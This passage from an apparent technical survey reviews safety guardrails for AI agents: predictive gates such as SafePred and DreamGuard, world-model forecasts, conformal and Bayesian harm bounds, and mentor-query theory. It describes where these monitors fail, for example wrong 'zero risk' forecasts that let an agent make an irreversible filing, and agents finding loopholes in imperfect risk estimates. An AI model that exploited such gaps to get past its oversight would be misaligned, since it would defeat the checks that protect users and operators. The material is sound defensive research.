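SafePred did best on every measure, and the gain in completed tasks is important because a gate can easily improve safety by stopping everything. However, just giving the agent the rules produced most of the safety gain on WASP. The evidence about delayed harm is also limited, because the unprotected agent broke the policy in only three of OS-Harm's 44 tasks with long-term risks. SafePred prevented all three violations. A general safety prompt did too, but with that prompt the agent completed only one of the 44 tasks.

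When several guardrails labelled each recorded step as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. This small difference suggests that much of SafePred's advantage came from the advice it gave the agent after a warning, and less from recognising more dangerous actions.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network to keep a running numerical summary of the agent's actions and observations. For each proposed action, the network predicts the next summary and uses it to compute two risk scores, one for immediate harm and one for danger that is building up over several steps. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, while SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds in the same tests.

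The network learned from SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk accumulates gradually. On runs held back from training, DreamGuard caught 96.3% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe ones. It stepped in an average of 3.6 steps before the first harmful action. The detection and false-alarm rates of every guardrail compared on SafetyDrift are multiples of 1/27, which suggests the test included only a few dozen runs.

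Lin and colleagues then used the same thresholds on three other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs caught by DreamGuard | Safe runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift (other runs used for training) | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

DreamGuard's false-alarm rate was eight times as high on AgentDojo as on SafetyDrift, so a threshold fitted to familiar runs didn't produce a similar false-alarm rate elsewhere. Its predictions still reduced false alarms on ASSE-Security. The rate there was 9.8%, compared with 25.4% for a version that scored the current state instead of the predicted next one, and both versions caught about the same number of unsafe runs.

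The same paper reports much weaker results for SafePred than SafePred's developers did. On SafetyDrift, SafePred caught 37.0% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 44.4% of safe ones. The tests aren't equivalent, because DreamGuard's developers scored warnings on recorded runs, where an agent can't respond to advice. They also had an interest in beating a rival. Still, the gap is a reason to look for evidence from researchers who weren't promoting their own guardrail.

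### Do the predictions cause the gains?

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, provide such evidence. They compared three ways of using predictions:

- **No prediction.** The agent acts on its own judgement.
- **Optional advice.** The agent can ask a world model about a proposed action, but may ignore the answer.
- **Enforced checking.** A gate checks proposed actions and blocks those whose predicted risk is too high. The agent then has to propose something else.

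The predictions follow SafePred's design, with one direct judgement about the next step and later risks. By default, the same language model acts as both agent and world model. The two environments are HarnessAudit, which has digital office work with rules about which tools, files and information the agent may use, and IS-Bench, which has simulated household tasks.

The digital safety score starts at 100 and falls each time the agent breaks a rule, and the completion score gives partial credit for unfinished work. For household tasks, the table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent demonstrably finished the task and met the safety requirements. Each cell lists the results for no prediction, optional advice and enforced checking, in that order.

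| Model | Digital safety | Digital completion | Household safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

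Enforced checking raised all four models' safety scores on the digital tasks. GPT-5.6-Terra's safety score rose from 72.5 to 78.3, but its completion fell from 89.8 to 85.2. GLM-5.3-Flash gained ten points in safety and lost eight in completion, while Qwen3.5-27B's completion fell only a little. On the household tasks, only Gemini-3.7-Flash improved. GPT-5.6-Terra finished slightly fewer of these tasks with enforced checking, and the share of its attempted actions that failed rose from 6.1% to 12.7%.

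Some of these differences may be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues measured the unprotected Qwen agent on digital tasks three times, as a baseline for different predictors, and got safety scores of 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8. Gemini's gain of 2.7 points is hardly larger than that spread. On household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra's safe success fell by 5.5 points when advice was available, but the model never requested any, so the content of the predictions can't have caused the fall.

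The effect on token use is clearer. Averaged across the models, a digital task took about 135,000 tokens without predictions, 288,000 with optional advice and 850,000 with enforced checking. Enforced checking therefore increased token use about sixfold on digital tasks, and it roughly tripled it on household tasks.

Agents also made poor use of optional advice. They asked for it in 25% to 47% of digital runs, depending on the model, and then changed the proposed action in about nine out of ten cases. Yet only 0% to 20% of the recorded corrections turned an unsafe action into a safe one. In one run, an agent prepared a compliance report and asked for a forecast because the filing was irreversible. The forecast was that filing carried zero risk, so the agent filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule. A wrong forecast of safety can be worse than no forecast if it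 replaces a check the agent would otherwise have made.

Optional advice still lowered the Qwen agent's digital safety by about five or six points when Gemini-3.7-Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash replaced Qwen as the world model. Enforced checking with these models raised it by about three or four points, less than with Qwen's own predictions.

#### High accuracy and missed risks

Zhao and colleagues next tested the predictions on their own, using recorded runs and seven models. Each model received the history of a run and a proposed action, and had to judge whether a particular action would be risky and which rules it would break. That action was either the proposed one or a later one, up to the sixth action in digital work and the third in the household.

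The models often remained fairly accurate while missing many risky actions, which is possible because most actions are safe. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are risky, and a model flags only ten of those and nothing else. It is right in 960 cases, an accuracy of 96%, but its miss rate is 80%. A model that calls every action safe would be 95% accurate. Similarly, Qwen3.5-27B was more accurate about the sixth action when it predicted one step at a time than when it judged that action directly, but it caught fewer of the risks.

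After the first action, several models caught a much smaller share of risks and were much less able to name a rule that the action would break. The decline was not uniform, and some household results recovered at later steps. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained specifically to simulate agents' environments, caught a comparatively stable share of risks when it judged the later action directly.

Part of the decline occurs because, to judge the sixth action, the model has to predict what the agent will do as well as how the environment will respond. A model could understand the effects of a deletion perfectly and still fail to predict that the agent will issue one five steps later. The test therefore measures how early a guardrail can warn about a run, and giving early warning is harder than predicting the consequences of a known action.

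#### Why inverted predictions looked safe

If better predictions cause the safety gains, spoiling the predictions should remove them. Zhao and colleagues tested this under enforced checking in digital work. These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B:

| What the agent and the gate received | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Correct verdict, unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
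| Inverted prediction | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of trying the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The inversion also made the gate block actions that the model rated safe and allow those it rated risky. Because most actions are safe, the gate blocked most of the agent's work. An agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules, which explains the safety score of 90.1 and the completion score of 13.7. Gemini-3.7-Flash was a more extreme case, with perfect safety and a completion score of 4.7. A gate's safety score is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of useful work.

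The results with unrelated explanations are weaker evidence against predictions than they may seem, because only the advice was replaced with irrelevant text. The gate still blocked actions using the original verdict, which came from a real prediction. Completion probably fell because the agent was told that its action was unacceptable but not why. For Gemini, unrelated, missing or damaged explanations lowered both safety and completion, so that model apparently used their content.

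The sandbox result distinguishes inaccurate predictions from poor use of accurate ones. In the sandbox, the gate tried each action in a copy of the environment and checked what happened. For Qwen and GLM, this was no safer than using the language model's predictions. For Gemini, safety rose from 72.2 to 82.4 and completion from 88.2 to 89.7. Better information about the next step can therefore help a lot, but not every agent benefits. Even an accurate check of one action does not show what the agent will do next.

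In one household run, a correct warning didn't prevent an unsafe action. The agent proposed pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip, and the gate blocked the action and advised switching the strip off. The agent tried, but the strip couldn't be switched off in the simulator. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model's output identified the strip as still live but rated the risk at 0.45, below the gate's threshold of 0.7. The gate let the action through, and the run failed both its safety check and its task.

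### Lacking information and failing to use it

An agent may act badly because it didn't know the state of the world, or despite knowing it. More accurate predictions fix only the first problem. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure the two problems separately.

Let $V(s,a)$ be the value to the agent of taking action $a$ when the true state is $s$, and average over the states that the agent considers possible. The expected loss from its chosen action splits into two parts:

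$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s\!\left[\max_{a'}V(s,a')\right]-\mathbb{E}_s[V(s,a)]}_{\text{total loss}}=\underbrace{\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_s[V(s,a')]-\mathbb{E}_s[V(s,a)]}_{\text{belief-action gap}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s\!\left[\max_{a'}V(s,a')\right]-\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_s[V(s,a')]}_{\text{value of knowing the state}}$$

Suppose an agent believes there is an 80% chance that a volume holds only test data and a 20% chance that it also holds live data. Deleting it is worth 1 in the first case and −10 in the second, and leaving it alone is worth 0. Deletion has an expected value of −1.2, so an agent that deletes the volume acts against its own belief and does 1.2 worse on average than if it had left the volume alone. With perfect knowledge, it would delete the volume only when that was safe and average 0.8, so its lack of information accounts for a further loss of 0.8.

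One study tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model, in a small grid where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers used the model's internal activations to estimate its beliefs about its position, the key and the door, and used its choices to infer how much it valued each state. Over 3,194 decisions, the belief-action gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to answer at once to 0.268 after it had reasoned, while the value of knowing the state rose from 0.214 to 0.314. The model's actions therefore matched its apparent beliefs more closely after reasoning, although those beliefs had become less precise.

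These figures depend on how well the researchers could infer the model's values. Their value model predicted 29.2% of actions in new states before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions. Because the first figure is so close to chance, the size of the initial gap is uncertain. More direct evidence comes from three cases in which the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported the wall when asked separately. These cases show that this can happen, but there are too few to show how often it does.

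In other experiments by Okcu and colleagues, the model usually settled on an action about halfway through its reasoning. Only 14 of 682 changes in its preferred action coincided with a change in whether one of its reports about the grid was correct. Adding a sentence that called its second choice correct always changed its preference when it gave its eventual action less than a 70% chance, but only 62.5% of the time when that chance was 95% or more. A guardrail's warning may therefore have more effect before the agent has settled on an action. However, the added sentence was unsupported, and the model may have followed it as readily as it would follow a correct forecast.

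### When causal structure helps with new actions

An agent may have to predict the combined effect of two changes it has only seen separately. A world model that has learned which variables affect which could combine the two effects, while one that has learned only overall patterns might fail. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) tested this in simulated systems of 10 or 20 variables, where the true consequences of every action are known.

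In training, each action set one variable to a chosen value. In testing, a planner received six possible actions, predicted three steps ahead for each, discarded those that looked unsafe and chose the most useful of the rest. If none looked safe, it took no action. Some tests used actions that set two variables at once, which never happened in training.

The causal model has a small network for each variable and learns which other variables influence that variable. When an action sets a variable, the model replaces that variable's network with the chosen value and leaves the other networks unchanged. Madapathi compared the causal model with three models that treat the whole system as one block. The score is the rate of safety violations, scaled so that a planner that knows the system's true rules scores 0 and a planner that assumes actions have no effect scores 1.

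| World model | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set | 20 variables, one set | 20 variables, two set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, using the observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Best model without causal structure | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Causal, using hidden variables it had to learn | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

For familiar actions in the smaller systems, the difference between 0.25 and 0.31 is within the noise. For the new two-variable actions, the causal model was clearly safer. In these comparisons, the planner specified for the models without causal structure exactly which variables an action sets. This help improved all of them, so part of their weakness came from handling actions badly rather than from modeling the system incorrectly.

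Causal structure made predictions worse when the model had to learn its own variables. An action on "variable 3" then changed the model's third internal number, which might not match the third real variable. Software agents often have named variables, such as database fields and configuration values, but Madapathi didn't test language models or real software.

These experiments cover only new combinations of known mechanisms. The simulated systems also follow the kind of rules the causal model assumes, which favours it. Even so, the model fell well short of the ideal planner, and giving it the true causal graph helped only a little. Madapathi attributes the remaining errors to noisy observations and imperfectly learned effects, and suggests adding uncertainty estimates and safety margins.

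The paper also withdraws its first version's claim that causal structure made the planner 36 times safer. The model behind that claim had learned no causal links. The test only required knowing that setting a variable changes it, and the rival model failed because the values lay outside its training range. A good safety result on "new actions" may therefore reflect a quirk of the test rather than any understanding of consequences.

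### Predicting what a robot will see

For robots, the predicted state can be a video. The model receives a camera image and a series of planned arm movements, and generates the frames the camera should record if the robot makes those movements. The video can look convincing and still show something impossible. In one example from *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the robot reaches for a pot and a green object appears in its gripper from nowhere.

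Their method, C³, marks the parts of a generated video that are likely to be wrong. The video model works on a compressed version of each frame, made up of small patches of numbers. A second, smaller network uses the video model's internal signals to estimate, for each part of each patch, the probability that its error is below a chosen limit. During training, the researchers compare the generated video with the real recording and score these probabilities with the Brier score or another proper scoring rule. They then turn the probabilities into a coloured overlay, with red where uncertainty is high. In the example with the pot, the overlay turned red around the green object.

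To test unfamiliar conditions, Mei and colleagues recorded 50 runs with a real robot arm, ten for each of five changes: unusual objects in the background, different lighting, more clutter, new target objects or arrangements, and a gripper with a towel or toy attached. The expected calibration error was about 0.10, and the largest gap in any confidence band was 0.17. Video quality fell noticeably, but the confidence estimates stayed fairly close to the actual error rates.

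The conditions were new mostly in appearance. The arm and the toy kitchen stayed the same, and the researchers chose attachments that didn't noticeably change how the robot moved. They didn't test a new mechanism, such as a much heavier object or a slippery surface. Mei and colleagues state that their theoretical guarantee of calibration holds only within the training distribution. The thousands of patches in a video also aren't independent, so the effective sample size is closer to 50 than to the number of patches.

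The confidence estimates were well calibrated but did not locate errors well. On ordinary test videos, the correlation between confidence and actual error was −0.37 for a version with one fixed error limit and −0.17 for the more flexible version, where −1 would be a perfect match. Generating several videos and measuring how much they differ, a substitute for an ensemble that needs less computation, gave a correlation of similar strength but took more computation than the confidence estimates.

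In *ConfAL-WM*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a similar confidence network to another video model and moved it to new simulated tasks with a different robot. They first retrained both networks on 6,248 recordings from the new setting, so the tasks were no longer entirely unfamiliar. The confidence estimates ranked patches reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.761 for detecting the 5% with the largest errors. But only roughly a quarter of those patches were among the 5% rated riskiest (an overlap of 0.130, measured as the number of patches in both groups divided by the number in either).

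This is good enough for choosing recordings for further training, which was Liu and colleagues' purpose. A gate on a robot's actions needs more precision, because a small error where the gripper touches a glass matters more than a large one in the background. It also needs a forecast of an event, such as the glass breaking, which a calibrated probability that part of an image is accurate doesn't provide.

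## Guarantees for unfamiliar situations and what they assume

Unlike an experiment, a mathematical guarantee can cover situations that nobody has tested, as long as they meet its assumptions. Four kinds of guarantee matter for an agent about to do something unfamiliar. Conformal prediction limits how often a forecast misses. Other results ensure calibration even if an opponent chooses the events, put an upper limit on the probability of harm, or limit the chance of catastrophe for an agent that can ask for help. Anyone relying on one of these guarantees has to check whether its assumptions still hold in the new situation, such as on a new hosting platform.

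### Conformal prediction

Suppose an agent predicts how many database records a command will change. Its developer has the predicted and true numbers for 99 past commands. The developer sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest and takes the 90th. For the next command, the range "prediction plus or minus the 90th error" has at least a 90% probability of containing the true number.

The general rule, as Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, state it, is to take the $k$th smallest of $n$ errors, where

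$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

and $\alpha$ is the tolerated miss rate. With 99 cases and a miss rate of 10%, $k$ is 90. The rule works because the new error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100 among the hundred errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The argument doesn't assume that the agent predicts well. A poor predictor just gets a wide range.

The rule assumes that the new command comes from the same source as the old ones. It also needs many past commands when misses must be rare. For a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the developer needs at least 999. With fewer, $k$ is larger than $n$, and the rule can guarantee only an infinite range.

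Even when the assumption holds, the 90% coverage is an average over all commands. If 5% of commands run on unfamiliar platforms, the ranges can miss all of those and still reach 90% overall by covering 94.7% of the familiar ones (0.95 × 94.7% = 90%). If the agent moves to work where half the commands are unfamiliar, coverage could fall to about 47%.

Using the forecast to choose actions can also break the assumption. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give an example with a controller that must keep a quantity $x$ from falling below zero. The controller's model predicts that pushing up raises $x$, but it actually lowers $x$. The old policy always pushed down, which raised $x$, so every calibration run was safe. A new controller uses the same model, with the conformal bound from those runs as a safety margin. Near zero, it pushes up hard to raise $x$ and instead drives it below zero. The model's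 error grows with the strength of the push, and the new controller pushes more than twice as hard as the old policy did, so the error at the boundary is at least twice the bound.

A gate on a software agent creates the same circular problem, because it changes which actions the agent takes, so errors measured before the gate was added may not describe the errors afterwards. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues change the controller in small steps, limit how much each step can increase the error, and collect new data after each one. They also review two common alternatives. Adaptive methods, which adjust the range after each miss, generally give no probability of staying safe. Weighted methods need an estimate of how much more likely each case is in the new setting than in the old one, and errors in that estimate weaken the coverage.

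### Limiting how far an agent departs from a safe policy

One part of the shift is known exactly. An agent may not know how the world will respond to an action, but its developer can compute how much more often a new policy would choose that action than an old one did. (A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.) Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, build a guarantee on this. They start from a policy $\pi_0$ whose risk is already acceptable and a new policy $\pi$ that earns more reward but may be unsafe. The agent then follows a compromise:

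$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) \propto \min\bigl(\pi(a \mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\bigr)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $x$ is the situation, and $\beta$ limits how far the agent can depart from the safe policy. Suppose the safe policy deletes an old volume 1% of the time and archives it 99% of the time, while the new policy deletes it 40% of the time and archives it 60%. With $\beta = 5$, deletion gets a weight of 0.05 and archiving keeps its 0.60, so the agent deletes about 7.7% of the time. If one deletion in ten causes damage and archiving never does, the risk per decision is 0.1% under the safe policy, 4% under the new policy and 0.77% under the constrained policy.

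The developer doesn't know the true damage rates, but can estimate the risk at any $\beta$ from the safe policy's records. If the compromise would choose an action five times as often, each recorded case of it counts about five times. Simply picking the boldest $\beta$ whose estimate looks safe would favour estimates that are too low by luck. Conformal Policy Control therefore starts from the most cautious limit and raises it gradually. At each step it adds the worst possible outcome for the next action to the estimate, and it stops before the total exceeds the tolerated risk $\alpha$. The expected harm $L$ of the next action, on a scale from 0 to $B$, then satisfies

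$$\mathbb{E}[L] \le \alpha + \max(\alpha, B-\alpha)\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how much the chosen limit would change, in relative terms, if one calibration case were different. This extra term can matter a great deal for rare harms. With $\alpha = 1\%$, $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the guaranteed limit is almost 3%.

Prinster and colleagues tested the approach on three kinds of task:

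- **Medical answers.** A related method removed doubtful claims from a language model's answers. It kept the share of false claims among the rest at or below every target level, and it kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives did.
- **Choosing data to learn from.** A learner picked records from three datasets, some of which an artificial rule had put off limits. The method held violations to the target of 20% while the learner's predictions improved.
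- **Designing sequences.** A small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem modelled on the design of biological molecules. Without control, the share of unusable sequences rose above 80%. Moderate control, with a tolerance above 60%, slightly improved the results because the model wasted fewer attempts.

These results support the method where failures are common and do little harm. A 20% chance of permanent data loss would be unacceptable, and the experiments don't test the lower failure rates that such harm would require. The weights in the theorem also take too much computation to calculate exactly, so the experiments use approximations.

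The method mostly avoids truly new actions. If the safe policy never issues a command, that command's weight is $\beta \times 0 = 0$, so the agent never issues it either. A new platform is harder to handle because the theorem assumes that the mix of situations stays the same. The safe policy may not be safe there, and the developer has no records to check. Prinster and colleagues also point out that their guarantee is an average over situations, which makes it less informative about whether a particular action is safe.

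### Calibration against any sequence of events

A much older result needs no assumption about where events come from. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can become calibrated on any sequence of events, even one that an opponent designs to defeat it.

The forecaster has to randomise. Suppose an opponent can predict each forecast and makes the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points. If the forecaster chooses partly at random, the opponent must decide whether the event happens before knowing the forecast, and this strategy stops working.

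*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster and a "rainmaker" who controls the weather. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, it could announce the true chance of rain each day, rounded to the nearest value on a grid. Over many days, the frequency of rain would match the forecasts. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to each of the rainmaker's strategies. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, which covers finite games where players may randomise, the forecaster must also have a single randomised strategy that does well against all of them. According to Hart, several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

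Hart also shows that $N^3$ rounds are enough to bring the average calibration error down to $1/N$, so 1,000 rounds are enough for an error of ten percentage points and a million for an error of one point. Recent work has improved this only slightly. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gives an algorithm whose total error over $T$ rounds grows more slowly than the classical $T^{2/3}$, and cites a proof that no method can do better than about $T^{0.544}$. Ignoring constant factors, a method that reached that limit would still need about 24,000 rounds for an average error of one point.

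#### Why this says little about the next action

Calibration of this kind describes the whole record and can reveal little about a single day. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), rain and sun alternate, and a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is as perfectly calibrated as one who gets every day right. They add that calibration is a doubtful test of expertise, since a guaranteed method lets a forecaster pass it without knowing anything about the weather.

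A forecaster can also have a low average error and still miss rare disasters. With a calibration error of one percentage point over a million rounds, 10,000 disasters could occur that the forecaster had rated impossible.

The method also needs to see the outcome of every round to learn from its mistakes, but a gate hides the outcomes of the actions it blocks. Learning theorists study a similar problem called apple tasting, in which a learner finds out the right answer only after making one of its two possible predictions. In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) examined the case where some rule available to the learner is always right. With full feedback, the number of mistakes over $T$ rounds either stays below a fixed limit or grows in proportion to $T$. With apple-tasting feedback, mistakes in some of the problems that had a fixed limit grow in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$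 instead, which means on the order of 1,000 mistakes over a million rounds.

An irreversible mistake is worse than missing feedback. If the first permanent loss of customer data shuts the company down, the forecaster has no later rounds in which to correct itself.

### Bounding harm by the worst plausible theory

A Bayesian approach starts from a list of theories about how the world works and gives each a probability. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the correct theory is on the list, but that we don't know which one it is. Averaging the theories' forecasts of harm could understate the danger if the other theories predict less harm than the correct one. Taking the highest forecast can't understate the danger, but it lets any far-fetched theory that predicts harm block an action. As a compromise, the paper proposes taking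 the highest forecast among the theories that are still plausible.

To decide which theories count as plausible, they rank them by posterior probability, meaning the probability after taking the data into account. The theory with rank $n$ stays in if

$$P(n) \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(m),$$

so its probability must be at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it.

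Suppose the agent has three theories about deleting the volume. The first, with probability 0.90, is that the live software uses a different volume, so the chance of harm is 0.001. The second, with probability 0.09, is that the live software uses this volume but a good backup exists, so the chance of harm is 0.01. The third, with probability 0.01, is that the live software uses this volume and the backups are on it too, so the chance of harm is 0.9.

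| Plausibility cut-off $\alpha$ | Theories that count | Upper bound on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.091 (1/11) | The first | 0.001 |
| Above 0.01, up to 0.091 | The first two | 0.01 |
| 0.01 or less | All three | 0.9 |

The average forecast is 1.1%, so a gate that blocks actions above 5% would allow the deletion if it used the average. With the same data, the gate would also allow the deletion if the developer chose a cut-off of 0.02, but would block it if the developer chose 0.01.

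#### What the bound guarantees

Let $P^*$ be the prior probability of the true theory. Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\alpha < \delta P^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the bound never falls below the true probability of harm for any action. The observations don't have to be independent or come from a stable source.

The proof uses the fact that data generated by the true theory are unlikely to count heavily against it. The chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below a twentieth of its starting value is at most 5%. As long as that doesn't happen, a cut-off below a twentieth of the starting value keeps the true theory in the plausible set, so the highest forecast in the set is at least as high as the true theory's forecast.

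Meeting this condition can require a very low cut-off. If the true theory started with a probability of 1%, 95% assurance requires $\alpha$ below 0.0005, so all three theories in the example count and the bound is 0.9. A cut-off of 0.05 would give 90% assurance only if the true theory started above 50%. With millions of possible theories, each starts with a tiny probability, and the cut-off must be so low that some surviving theory may predict harm from almost any action.

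If observations are independent and come from one fixed source, a simpler rule is safe after enough data, though the theorem does not specify how much. The rule multiplies each theory's probability by its forecast of harm, then uses the forecast of the theory with the highest product. In the example, the products are 0.0009, 0.0009 and 0.009, so the rule uses the third theory's forecast of 0.9.

#### When the true theory is missing

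Both results require the true theory to be on the list. If nobody included the possibility that the backups share the volume, the bound can't rise above 0.01, however low the cut-off is. More data from familiar platforms won't reveal that a theory is missing, because the theories on the list may explain those data perfectly.

But if the true theory is on the list, the bound handles hidden rules well. In Young's example, familiar data contain no information about the new setting, so the theories for the two values of the hidden bit stay equally probable, and the bound stays at the worse of their two forecasts, until the agent makes an observation in the new setting. An ensemble whose members had all converged on 50% would provide no such warning.

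Bengio and colleagues tested the bound in a small game with ten possible actions and up to 25 turns. Each action gave a random reward, and a reward that was too high caused an explosion that ended the game. The agent considered 1,024 theories, few enough to calculate every probability exactly. With a cut-off near 0, the gate rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. Explosions were frequent when the cut-off was near 1. At cut-offs in between, the bound did about as well as the ordinary average, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer. The experiment confirms the trade-off between safety and reward but doesn't show that the bound is better in practice than the average.

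When a gate allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of harm, the agent often died even if the gate used the true theory. Bengio and colleagues note that 25 actions with a 10% risk each would give about a 93% chance of death. A threshold for single actions therefore needs to account for how many actions the agent will take.

#### Towards a practical version

Bengio's summary of the work, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, describes the tests as toy settings. The 2024 paper lists what is missing for real use. Nobody can compute exact probabilities for all theories of a real computer system, and a search for the most cautious plausible theory would have to run before every action. Developers also need a way to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into something that can be assigned a probability, and a way to keep the agent from finding loopholes in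 an imperfect risk estimate.

Later work has focused on the predictor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that estimates probabilities without pursuing goals and can act as a guardrail by checking the actions of other AI systems. Its estimates become undefined when the assumed situation has a probability of practically zero, and the paper suggests that the guardrail could reject such queries. Rejecting them is a sensible default for unfamiliar situations, provided the system identifies those situations as improbable.

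*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal safety argument for the design. Its guardrail compares the log-odds of harm if the system acts with the log-odds if it abstains, and blocks the action when the difference is too large. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that understates harm in a coordinated way. This addresses the worry that a powerful predictor might deceive its users.

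The safety guarantee doesn't cover a predictor's honest mistakes, meaning those caused by too little data or computing power. Bengio and colleagues define safety relative to the Bayesian probabilities given the available data, not relative to the truth. Such mistakes are likely on an unfamiliar platform. The guardrail also uses the predictor's overall probability of harm instead of the highest probability given by any plausible theory. In the example with three theories, that would be 1.1% instead of 90%.

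The design also depends on separating facts from claims that someone made. The paper specifies what this step must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement by LawZero, the nonprofit behind the project, describes the argument as a foundation and proposes experiments to test its assumptions. For now, developers can't carry out the theorem's computation for real systems, and the design's guarantee doesn't cover errors that come from ignorance.

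### Asking for help

An agent that can't work out the consequences of an action may be able to ask someone who knows. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) analyses an agent that meets a new input in each round and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the right action. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the chance of survival is the product of these chances over all rounds. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own.

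The agent never sees how close it came to disaster, so it learns only from the mentor. It can reuse the mentor's answer for one input on similar inputs because of an assumption called local generalization. Under this assumption, doing so adds a risk of at most $L$ times the distance between the two inputs, for some constant $L$.

#### Why a learner must keep asking in general

The paper's first theorem shows that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the agent's regret approaches 1 in the worst case, which means the agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor would certainly have avoided one.

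The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections. Each section has its own safe action, and knowing it for one section doesn't help the agent find it for the others. Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 equal sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it can only guess between two actions in those, and it guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds.

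Local generalization keeps the added risk from each wrong guess small, because the two actions are equally safe at the borders between sections and can differ only a little in the middle. With $L = 1$, a wrong guess adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000. But after 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent has only about a 1 in 75,000 chance of having avoided disaster. An agent could therefore look safe on every action and still be almost certain to cause a disaster in the long run.

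#### When questions can become rare

The second theorem is positive. If the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless, then both the agent's regret and the rate at which it asks the mentor for help go to zero as the number of rounds grows.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy, queries the mentor at random times, and lowers the weights of policies that don't match the answers. This makes mistakes rare. It also queries the mentor whenever the current input is far from every earlier input on which the mentor took the action the algorithm has selected. Any remaining mistake then happens close to a known case, where local generalization keeps the added risk small. Because mistakes are rare and each adds little risk, the total added risk shrinks to zero.

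These bounds can shrink very slowly. If $n$ numbers describe each input, the bound on regret falls roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the bound on the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question falls roughly as $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, after a million rounds with $n = 1$ the bounds are about 0.01 for regret and 10% of rounds for questions. With $n = 10$, they are 0.52 and 72%. An agent may do better than these upper limits, but a software agent's situation takes far more than ten numbers to describe.

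A new platform can also break the assumptions. If two platforms look the same to the agent but only one keeps a recoverable copy of a deleted volume, a mentor's approval of a deletion on that platform could lead the agent to delete data permanently on the other. Plaut and colleagues suggest using an out-of-distribution detector to decide when an input is unfamiliar, but a detector can't distinguish such platforms either. The mentor also has to know whether the data can be recovered. The theorem compares the agent with the mentor, so an agent that copies a careless administrator can have no regret and still lose the data.

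#### Earning reward as well as staying safe

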